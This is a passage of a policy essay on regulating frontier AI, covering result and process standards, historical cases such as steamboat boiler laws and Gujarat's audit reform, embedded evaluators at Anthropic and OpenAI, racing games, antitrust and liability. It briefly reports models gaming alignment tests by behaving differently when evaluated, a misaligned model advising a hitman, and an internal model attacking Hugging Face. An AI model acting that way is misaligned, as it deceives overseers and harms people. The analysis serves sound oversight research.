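Some useful techniques already exist, mostly in ordinary computer security. A developer can encrypt its models' parameters, cut test machines off from the internet and keep logs that its agents cannot alter. A regulator could require these measures now with little risk of being wrong, and they are directly relevant to failures like the Hugging Face break-in.

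Nobody has a comparable technique for making a model's aims reliable. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes a model that researchers trained on insecure code. It wrote insecure code, as they expected, but it also advised users who were unhappy with a spouse to hire a hitman. Rule-writers cannot safely tell every developer how to train its models if they are unable to predict such side effects.

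Results are easier to specify, and tests of software are easier to repeat than tests of bridges. If a model fails none of *n* independent tests, its true failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. Showing that a failure happens less than once in a million conversations therefore takes about three million tests, which a computer can run. But this estimate applies to real use only if the tests resemble it and the model behaves the same way in both.

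Volkswagen's diesel cars met American emissions limits in the laboratory because their software detected the test. In 2015, regulators revealed that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a model can learn to behave differently during tests even if nobody intends it to. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has made models safer or taught them to game the developers' alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as intended.

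Dangerous capabilities are also hard to measure. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. A result standard such as "no model may exceed this level" requires such a limit. Result standards are more practical for common harms. For example, a standard could limit how often a model gives a dangerous answer to a known type of request.

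Frontier AI clearly meets one condition for a process standard, since developers know far more about their models than officials do. It is less certain that developers will act in good faith, because a company can comply by writing a plan and then ignoring it. The best evidence that process standards can work despite this comes from factories. In the 1990s, 14 American states adopted laws on toxic chemicals. Most of these laws required plants to write plans for using or releasing less, but not to carry them out. Lori Bennear (2007) compared about 31,000 plants and found that those covered by such laws cut their releases more than others did, though the effect seems to have faded after about six years. Planning may have revealed cheap improvements that eventually ran out.

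A developer acting in good faith can also miss its own failures. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. An outside check is therefore useful even when nobody suspects a developer of lying.

### The steamboat laws

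In April 1838 the boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati, leaving about 150 people dead or missing. Congress passed a safety law that summer. It required owners to have hulls and boilers inspected and to carry "suitable" lifeboats, but it did not say what test a boiler had to pass. Federal district judges appointed the inspectors. The judges knew little about boilers, and many of the people who understood them had money in the business. Owners paid the inspectors $5 for each inspection.

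Congress had access to better knowledge. The Franklin Institute in Philadelphia had used Treasury money to run experiments on boilers, and in 1836 it published an explanation of why they exploded, along with a draft law. Congress left most of this detail out of the law it passed. Between 1841 and 1848, about 70 steamboat explosions killed some 625 people.

In 1852 Congress prescribed specific techniques. Inspectors had to test each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure, and no boiler could run above 110 pounds per square inch. Pilots and engineers needed licences. The government now paid inspectors a salary, so they no longer depended on fees from the owners whose boilers they inspected. By one count, explosions killed 1,155 people from 1848 to 1852 and 224 from 1854 to 1858.

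The fall was probably too large to be due to chance, but traffic and boat design were also changing, and the effects of the new tests and the new salaries can't be separated in the figures. Enforcement remained local and uneven. In 1865 the *Sultana* left Vicksburg with a badly patched boiler and more than 2,000 people aboard, and its explosion killed well over 1,000 of them. Congress created a central inspection service in 1871.

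Techniques for containing AI agents are known and a law could require them, so regulators are roughly where Congress was in 1852. On the reliability of models' aims, they are closer to where it was in 1830, before the boiler experiments. Cotra therefore thinks that talk of auditing and verification is premature. She wants outside groups to investigate how likely people are to lose control of AI, and to publish as much of their evidence as possible so that developers and independent scientists can agree on standards later. Hadfield proposes a confidential government register in which developers would record how they trained their most advanced models, what tests they ran and what risks they know of. It would impose no safety standard at first, but officials could use it to compare developers and learn what a sensible standard might require.

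### New Zealand's leaking houses

New Zealand moved in the opposite direction. Its Building Act of 1991 and the code that followed largely replaced detailed rules with required results. Outer walls, for example, had to keep out water that could damage the building, and most cladding had to last at least 15 years. Builders could choose how to meet these requirements. Owners and developers could also hire a private certifier to approve the work instead of the local council.

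Many builders adopted a Mediterranean style with flat plaster-like walls and little or no overhanging roof. They often fixed the cladding straight onto the frame, with no gap for water to drain. From the mid-1990s the timber standard also let them frame houses in untreated pine, which rots quickly when wet. In 2009 the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that about 42,000 homes were affected, within a range of 22,000 to 89,000, and that the total cost would be NZ$11.3 billion.

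An inspector could not tell whether a new wall would stay dry for 15 years. By the time a leak appeared, the company that built the house had often dissolved. The political scientist Peter May (2003), in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes*, blamed weak accountability. The code let builders choose their methods, but nobody reliably held them to the result.

The result standard was not the only cause of the leaks. Thousands of apartments around Vancouver leaked in the same period under a more prescriptive code. Private certifiers cannot explain the whole failure either, because homes that councils had approved also leaked. Still, a standard of "keep the water out" protects buyers only if someone can test for leaks before the buyers move in. A rule that a model must not help anyone start an epidemic has the same weakness, and the damage would be much harder to repair.

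New Zealand rewrote its building law in 2004, brought back more detailed guidance on walls and timber, and tightened control over the people who approve buildings.

### Why an auditor may shade its findings

Process standards and many result standards rely on audits. If the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor can lose its client by reporting honestly. Suppose an auditor expects to earn $10 million from a developer over the next five years, and an unfavourable report would raise the chance of losing that work by 30 percentage points. Reporting honestly would then cost the auditor $3 million on average. Suppose too that a misleading report would cost it $20 million in fines and lost business if exposed, but the chance of exposure is only 5 percent. The expected penalty is $1 million, so the auditor would be $2 million better off on average if it misled.

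If someone repeated enough of the evaluator's work to raise the chance of exposure to 25 percent, the expected penalty would be $5 million and the evaluator would make more money by reporting honestly. A government could also assign evaluators at random, so that an unfavourable report no longer affected an evaluator's chance of getting the next job.

An auditor can usually shade a finding without lying outright, by accepting the company's explanation of an odd result or describing a serious weakness as an area for improvement. The temptation is greater when the auditor also sells the client other services. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other services, mostly consulting. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts in accounts that Andersen had approved.

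### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, required many polluting factories to hire an accredited auditor every year. The factories chose and paid their auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

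The researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups for two years. One group kept the old system. In the other, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Technical staff then returned to some of the factories, without warning the auditors, and measured the same pollutants again. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were.

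Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59 percent did. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories they audited also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

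Because factories were placed in each group by chance, the new system almost certainly caused the difference. But the researchers introduced most of the changes together, so their results don't show how much each one contributed. The regulator also mattered, because it could fine or close a factory when an honest audit exposed violations. In 2015 Gujarat made the random assignment of auditors part of its official audit scheme.

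Honest auditing was easier in Gujarat than it would be for AI, because a second team could measure a smokestack's pollution with the same instrument and the law already set the limit. If two evaluators disagree about whether a model is likely to deceive its developer, they may have no instrument to settle the matter.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026 the two companies began letting outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that six people from METR would have access like an employee's, including company laptops, office space and internal tools. It compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside the largest banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories the two agreed on in advance, such as customer data or details of how its models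 are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had made a similar promise in September. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a limited task. METR, for example, will look for misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct the developer did not intend, in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning is a form of training that rewards successful actions. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of organisations but argues that the access falls short of what Altman pledged. Many safety researchers agree, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

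The terms vary. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that worked at OpenAI for four months, with the right to explain publicly what limited its work. Under a further condition quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. An employee's remark that a safety test had been rushed, for instance, might not reach the public, although Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

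Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the conditions of a six-week project. Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap because the main attacker in the Hugging Face break-in was such a model. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.

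| Question | Gujarat's reformed audits | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | Random assignment | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff |
| Who pays? | A central fund | Anthropic says evaluators should not depend on it financially | Transluce accepts no payment; OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Does anyone repeat the work? | Yes, for a sample | No arrangement announced | No arrangement announced |
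| Who limits publication? | Reports go to the regulator | Anthropic, in narrow categories | OpenAI, by requesting redactions and barring results on internal-only models |

These arrangements remove most of the direct financial conflict but leave a conflict over access, because each company decides whom to invite and for how long. Transluce and OpenAI intend to agree on a broader assessment in early 2027, and an evaluator hoping for such an invitation has some reason to be lenient. Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz thinks its project looks like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion.

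### What METR's reviews found

METR's published record shows little sign that access has made it lenient. When METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from models automating research was very low but said the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its own conclusion partly on evidence that appeared after the model's release.

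In October METR staff reviewed Anthropic's next report, which had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought "low" was probably right, but they attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

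If the risk is low mainly because capabilities are limited, that reason weakens with each more capable model, and Anthropic could follow a process standard perfectly and still fail to detect the danger. The review was also fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, before METR received its wider access. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

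METR's November work drew on far more internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic heavily redacted the accompanying assessment of research speed. It could do so because it had the right to remove any non-public information, which went far beyond the narrow categories it had announced in October. METR listed what it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are, but they cannot check METR's reasoning.

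In Gujarat, a second team could repeat an auditor's measurements. For frontier AI, the nearest substitute is to have outside scientists examine the evidence, and redactions prevent that. Cotra argues that publishing evidence also makes it harder for companies to get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators. Where publication would expose trade secrets or help attackers, a government agency could repeat part of the work in private.

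A law could borrow the rest of the Gujarat design. Developers would pay a levy into a fund, an agency would assign evaluators from an approved list, and a second team would redo a sample of the tests. The main obstacle is a shortage of people able to do the work. With only a handful of capable organisations, random assignment might send an evaluator of biological risks to examine a monitoring system, and excluding everyone with ties to a developer could leave nobody to assign. The agency would first have to identify which evaluators are qualified for each task, then choose randomly among them.

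### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, would give private bodies a larger role. Clark works at Anthropic, a company their system would regulate. They argue that legislatures cannot turn broad goals into technical rules quickly enough, which they call a technical deficit, and that leaving the rules to industry creates a democratic deficit, because decisions about acceptable risk belong to accountable governments.

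In this system, a government sets the results it wants, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions that a bank's AI may approve. It then licenses private regulators that can show they achieve those results, and each company must hire one. The regulators can write rules, inspect companies and build their own monitoring software. They compete for clients, which gives them a reason to find cheaper and better ways to supervise.

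Companies may prefer a lenient regulator. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), by Victor Manuel Bennett and colleagues, examined about 28 million vehicle emissions tests in New York State, where drivers choose among private garages. It found that garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and that drivers tended not to return to a garage that had failed them. New York licensed and monitored the garages, but this did not prevent leniency.

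Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by auditing the private regulators against the required results. That could work for fraud, because banks handle millions of transactions and a lax regulator's clients would soon have visibly more fraud. It works poorly for catastrophes. Suppose a strict regulator's clients have a 0.1 percent chance of causing a disaster each year and a lax regulator's clients have a 1 percent chance. After ten years, the strict regulator has a 99 percent chance of a clean record and the lax one has a 90 percent chance. The government could not tell them apart by results and would have to judge their methods, which requires the expertise that the market was supposed to supply.

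Another difficulty is that there are few frontier developers, so a private regulator could come to depend on one very large client, much as Andersen depended on Enron. Assigning regulators to developers at random would reduce that dependence, but also remove the competition for clients that Hadfield and Clark expect to drive innovation. A government could keep some competition by having regulators compete for licences, for example by finding faults that officials had planted in test models, and then assign the winners to developers itself. The regulators' independence would matter even more if a certificate also protected the developer from lawsuits, as some proposals would have it, because a lax regulator would then weaken liability as well.

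## Collective action problems and common limits

A developer can know that rushing is dangerous, expect a disaster to harm it too, and still rush because its rivals will. In a collective action problem, unlike an externality, the developers as well as outsiders would prefer a different result.

Some developers say they are in this position. The Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that it expected the company to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a market leader was offering to halt its most lucrative products if its competitors did so too. After the Hugging Face break-in, Sam Altman said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Such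 statements are easy to make, so the incentives behind them matter more.

### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to test carefully or rush. The numbers measure how good each outcome is for each developer, counting its profits and its own share of the harm from any disaster.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
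| A rushes | A gets 4, B gets 0 | 1 each |

A does better by rushing whatever B does. It gets 4 rather than 3 if B is careful, and 1 rather than 0 if B rushes. The same is true of B, so both rush and get 1, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose a law imposes a penalty *p* on rushing. Rushing then brings 4 − *p* against a careful rival and 1 − *p* against a rival that rushes. If *p* is above 1, these payoffs are lower than the 3 and 0 that care would bring, respectively. Care is therefore the best choice for both developers, so each gets 3 and neither incurs the penalty.

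Damages could act as this penalty, but they come late and are uncertain, while a developer that rushes can take customers from a slower rival immediately. Disclosure can't help in this game, because rushing is better for A by exactly 1, however much A knows about B's plans.

The penalty also has to apply to both developers. If it is 2 and B is outside the law, A stays careful, because 0 is better than 1 − 2 = −1. B still rushes and collects 4, so the public is still at risk. A got 1 before the law and now gets 0, so it has good reason to lobby for repeal or move abroad.

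### When assurance is enough

Rushing alone might bring less than 4, for example if customers distrust a developer that skips tests. If it brings 2, a developer does better to be careful when its rival is careful (3 rather than 2) and to rush when its rival rushes (1 rather than 0). Each developer's choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do. If A thinks B will be careful with probability *q*, care brings A an average of 3*q* and rushing brings 2*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + *q*. Care is better when *q* is above one half.

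In this version, verified disclosure can be enough. If outside evaluators confirm that B has slowed down, A will slow down too, with no penalty needed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls placing evaluators inside developers the key step for verifying any commitment on pace.

Repeated play can encourage care even when rushing alone brings 4. Suppose the developers play many rounds, and each permanently stops being careful once its rival rushes. A developer that rushes first gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, while continued care would have brought 3 each time. Care is better if the developer values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. This incentive fails if rivals can't detect a rush, or if a developer expects one successful rush to put it permanently ahead.

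Amodei thinks that careful companies gain more than people assume. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done so. This would reduce what a company gains by rushing alone, though Amodei accepts that commercial competition also encourages rushing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic also encourages its rivals to race by staying near the front. Recruits may also praise a practice just to fit in. The effect may be real for practices that demand little of a company, but it is weaker evidence that a company would give up months of development.

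### A race with many developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) extends the problem to any number *n* of teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down.

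The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the enmity between teams. Teams do not mind who wins when *e* is 0, but a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers *s* by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by about *ε*/*μ*, and winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it also adds a risk of *ε* in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. Every team makes the same calculation and takes the same precautions, so the race makes AI more dangerous while each team still wins with probability 1/*n*.

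With *e* at 1 and *μ* at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0 percent | 60 percent |
| Only its own capability | 33 percent | 67 percent |
| Everyone's capability | 42 percent | 67 percent |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. With *e* at 0.5 and *μ* at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent. The risk falls because only weak teams cut their precautions in that case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

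The risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When all capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins, but the size of its lead determines how careful it can be. If *e* is 1 and the lead is 0.1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90 percent. More precautions would give the second team a reason to cut its own and overtake. Public knowledge can still be safer than private knowledge. With two teams and both *e* and *μ* at 0.5, the risk is 67 percent if all capabilities are public and 78 percent if each team knows only its own.

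These percentages are not forecasts, because the model's race ends with a single winner, while real developers sell competing AI systems year after year. But the result about leads is worrying for frontier AI, because public tests show roughly who is ahead and the leading companies are close together.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, which would leave customers with fewer suppliers. Their model also gives governments a reason to be careful about what developers tell one another, because learning about a rival's capabilities may lead a developer to cut corners, even though learning about the rival's precautions can reassure it. Requiring every developer to take a minimum level of precautions would avoid this problem, because no developer could go below that level to move faster, whatever it knew about its rivals.

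### Slowing down alone

Anthropic's decisions in 2026 are consistent with the idea that a developer can be more careful when it is ahead. In February it changed its safety policy, and the law firm Cravath (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer commit to unilaterally delaying potentially dangerous research if it believed it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

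The delay gained much less time for everyone else. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports modelling of its effect by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The median estimate is that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic delayed one training run but continued its research, so it can probably start the run in January with better methods than it had in November. The estimate does not measure whether Anthropic used the time to make its own model safer, which was the main purpose of the delay.

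Amodei also proposes a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. He assumes, generously, that the law takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. If that version lasted throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These estimates are all medians of wide ranges.

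A waiting period is easier to check than a ban on models above some level of danger, because an inspector can compare dates. Someone would still have to decide which models are "significantly" more capable. Lifland prefers to limit the computing power developers may use for AI research. Officials would then not have to measure a model's abilities, but they would have to distinguish research from other computing.

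OpenAI also paused training after the Hugging Face break-in. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step but the frontier needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". In late September, six AI companies and President Trump signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". A voluntary accord like this may spread good practices, but it does little to change the incentive to rush.

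Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should set its own pace. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown. A limit that keeps every company in its current position benefits the leader most, which is a good reason to let a legislature set it and to look closely at how it would affect newcomers.

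### Antitrust and private agreements

Developers that all want to slow down might agree to do so, but in the United States the agreement could be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn some kinds, such as agreements to limit output, without considering any justification. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement not to develop or release products.

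Felstead considers a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and notifies the other developers, which stop work on similar models. They resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but also little assurance that the others will stop. Separate contracts with a shared auditor would be easier to defend than a formal agreement among the companies. Firm commitments, verification and consequences for defectors make a pause effective, but they also help a plaintiff prove that the companies made an agreement.

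Safety may not be an accepted defence under antitrust law. An association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because the harm from AI could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people outside any transaction. But a company that relied on this defence would risk years of litigation and triple damages.

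In the first lawsuit, filed on 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need an antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day a colleague of his confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs cite this as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. The public statements show that the companies cooperated, but not that they agreed on how fast to improve their products.

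Companies can do some safety work together with much less antitrust risk. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's released models, which Lawfare describes as the first exercise of its kind. Miller, a lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law allows more of this work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Clearer official guidance would help. Just Security notes that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024. The agencies asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026.

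AI companies have also asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it a ruse. The suspicion is reasonable, because a broad exemption would let the largest developers choose a pace that suited them and set conditions that newcomers could not meet.

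A statute would avoid the legal risk and most of this danger. Congress would set the limit, and a company that obeys the law is not conspiring with its rivals. Licences are one way to bind every domestic developer. Even the plaintiffs in the September lawsuit say they do not object to AI companies asking the government for rules, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Companies could still lobby for a limit that favoured them, but others could object during the process.

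### Developers beyond the law's reach

A national law may leave foreign developers free to rush, as developer B was when the penalty applied only to developer A. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) argues that this defeats attempts to restrain frontier AI development, but not rules on how people use AI within a country. Koonin, a former science official at the US Department of Energy, bases his case on verification, AI's benefits and the self-interest of states.

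Nuclear inspectors can look for enrichment plants and uranium. Koonin argues that AI inspectors would have nothing comparable to look for, because a data centre that trains a dangerous model looks much like one that forecasts the weather, and anyone can copy the finished model in seconds. He thinks a determined developer needs only "a credit card and a cloud account".

Inspectors could verify a common limit more easily for developers at the frontier than for those behind it, because training a leading model is very expensive and requires a large number of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. Inspectors could count the chips and visit the data centres, although they would still need a way to learn what the computers were doing. Inspection could support a temporary limit at the frontier but not permanent control, because the best open-weight models are only months behind and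 better methods can reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

Koonin argues that doctors, farmers and software developers would all oppose restraint because they benefit from AI, whereas most countries gave up little by forgoing nuclear weapons. This is a strong objection to a long halt in development, but a weaker one to the waiting period, which would let AI companies sell a new model immediately and restrict only its use in building the next one. Patients would still lose something if a later model that could have helped them arrived months late.

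He also warns that a developer unhappy with national rules could move abroad. Some might, but a country can apply its rules to any developer that wants to sell there, as the European Union does. A developer that moved would also need chips and data centres in its new country.

A national limit can be worthwhile even if foreign developers ignore it, as long as the country's lead is large enough to absorb the delay. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. He thinks this leaves time for reasonable precautions, and he wants export controls to slow China down. Koonin calls regulation that slows only Western development "strategic abdication dressed in the language of precaution". That description does not fit a security measure that delays development by a few weeks, and Koonin himself would let a government body inspect developers' safety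 records.

Lifland strengthens Koonin's argument but draws the opposite conclusion from it. He believes making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. He therefore wants the United States to pause as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If he is right about the time needed, a national limit can help start negotiations but cannot replace an agreement.

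### Montreal and Kyoto

Koonin doubts that such an agreement would last. He argues that countries comply when doing so requires little sacrifice and defect otherwise, and he cites the Kyoto Protocol as one of several climate agreements that fell far short of their goals. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer from chemicals such as CFCs, is evidence against his view.

| | Montreal Protocol (1987) | Kyoto Protocol (1997) |
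|---|---|---|
| Binding limits for industrialised countries | Yes | Yes |
| Binding limits for developing countries | Yes, after a delay and with financial help | No |
| Consequence of staying outside | Members stop trading the chemicals with the country | No trade penalty |
| Participation | Every member of the United Nations by 2009 | The United States never ratified it and Canada withdrew |

The Montreal Protocol's trade ban gave countries a reason to join. A country that stayed outside could keep making CFCs, but it lost more suppliers and customers each time another country joined. In the two-developer game, the ban is like lowering an outsider's payoff for rushing alone from 4 to 2. If the members are careful, the outsider gets 3 by joining them and only 2 by staying out. The treaty's fund for developing countries also helped by reducing what membership cost them.

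A country could stay out of the Kyoto Protocol without losing any trade, and might even attract factories from countries with emissions limits. Nearly all the countries that remained bound by their targets met them, some by buying credits and some because their economies had shrunk. But global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by roughly half between 1990 and 2012, largely in countries without binding limits. Kyoto's main weakness was therefore limited participation rather than cheating by members.

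The trade ban was only one reason Montreal succeeded. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they developed affordable substitutes. Montreal was also much more favorable than Kyoto to the United States, the country whose participation mattered most. American officials estimated in the 1980s that Montreal's cuts would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it more than $1 trillion in benefits, even if no other country joined. For Kyoto, the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer estimated that the United States would pay far more than it gained.

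A few companies make frontier AI models and chips, as was the case with CFCs. But countries expect to gain a great deal from continuing to develop AI, as they do from using fossil fuels, and AI could also give them military power. Koonin would limit international agreements to narrow dangers, such as AI systems that design biological weapons or attack nuclear command systems. Countries would give up few benefits under such agreements, so even a weak penalty might keep them from leaving. Limits on the general pace of development would need a much stronger penalty.

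The obvious trade measure is to sell advanced chips and cloud computing only to countries that accept the limit. American export controls already restrict China's access to advanced chips, but because they are intended to keep China behind, they give it no reason to slow down. They would work like the Montreal Protocol's trade ban only if China could regain access by accepting verified limits. The United States would then have to let China buy some of the chips that help the United States stay ahead.

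## Tail catastrophes and licensing

Even if all developers obey the same limit, they can still cause a disaster that none of them could pay for. Most of the harm would fall on people who had no part in the decision, which makes a tail catastrophe an externality. It needs separate treatment because it is too large for the remedies that work for smaller externalities.

Liability depends on a defendant that can pay, a court that can order payment, and a company that knows roughly what risk it is running. An epidemic that killed tens of millions would cost more than any developer owns. It might also close the courts. In the spring of 2020, courts across the United States suspended jury trials because of Covid-19, which was much less deadly than an engineered disease could be. Developers also cannot estimate how often such epidemics happen by observing several of them.

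These problems begin at different levels of harm. A harm that a large developer could easily pay for might bankrupt a start-up, while the courts would still function after almost any accident. A tail catastrophe is therefore an externality too large for damages to work, and the size at which they stop working differs from company to company.

### A developer that cannot pay

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) showed that a judgment-proof company, one whose assets are too small to cover the harm it could cause, takes too little care and may also take up activities that are too dangerous to be worthwhile. His example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

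Consider a developer with $100 billion in assets whose model has a 0.02 percent chance of helping someone start an epidemic that does $10 trillion of damage. A safeguard would halve that chance and so reduce the expected harm by $1 billion. Even under strict liability, however, the developer can lose no more than its assets, so the safeguard would save it only 0.01 percent of $100 billion, or $10 million. The developer would reject the safeguard if it cost $11 million.

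Negligence does slightly better because a careful developer owes nothing. Adopting the safeguard would remove its whole expected payment of $20 million. Shavell proved that negligence can lead companies to take proper care even when their assets are smaller than the harm they might cause. But this advantage is tiny when the harm is a hundred times the assets, since the developer would spend at most $20 million on a safeguard worth $1 billion to everyone else.

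*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) examines both remedies, but no developer could set aside $10 trillion.

### How much of the harm lies out of reach

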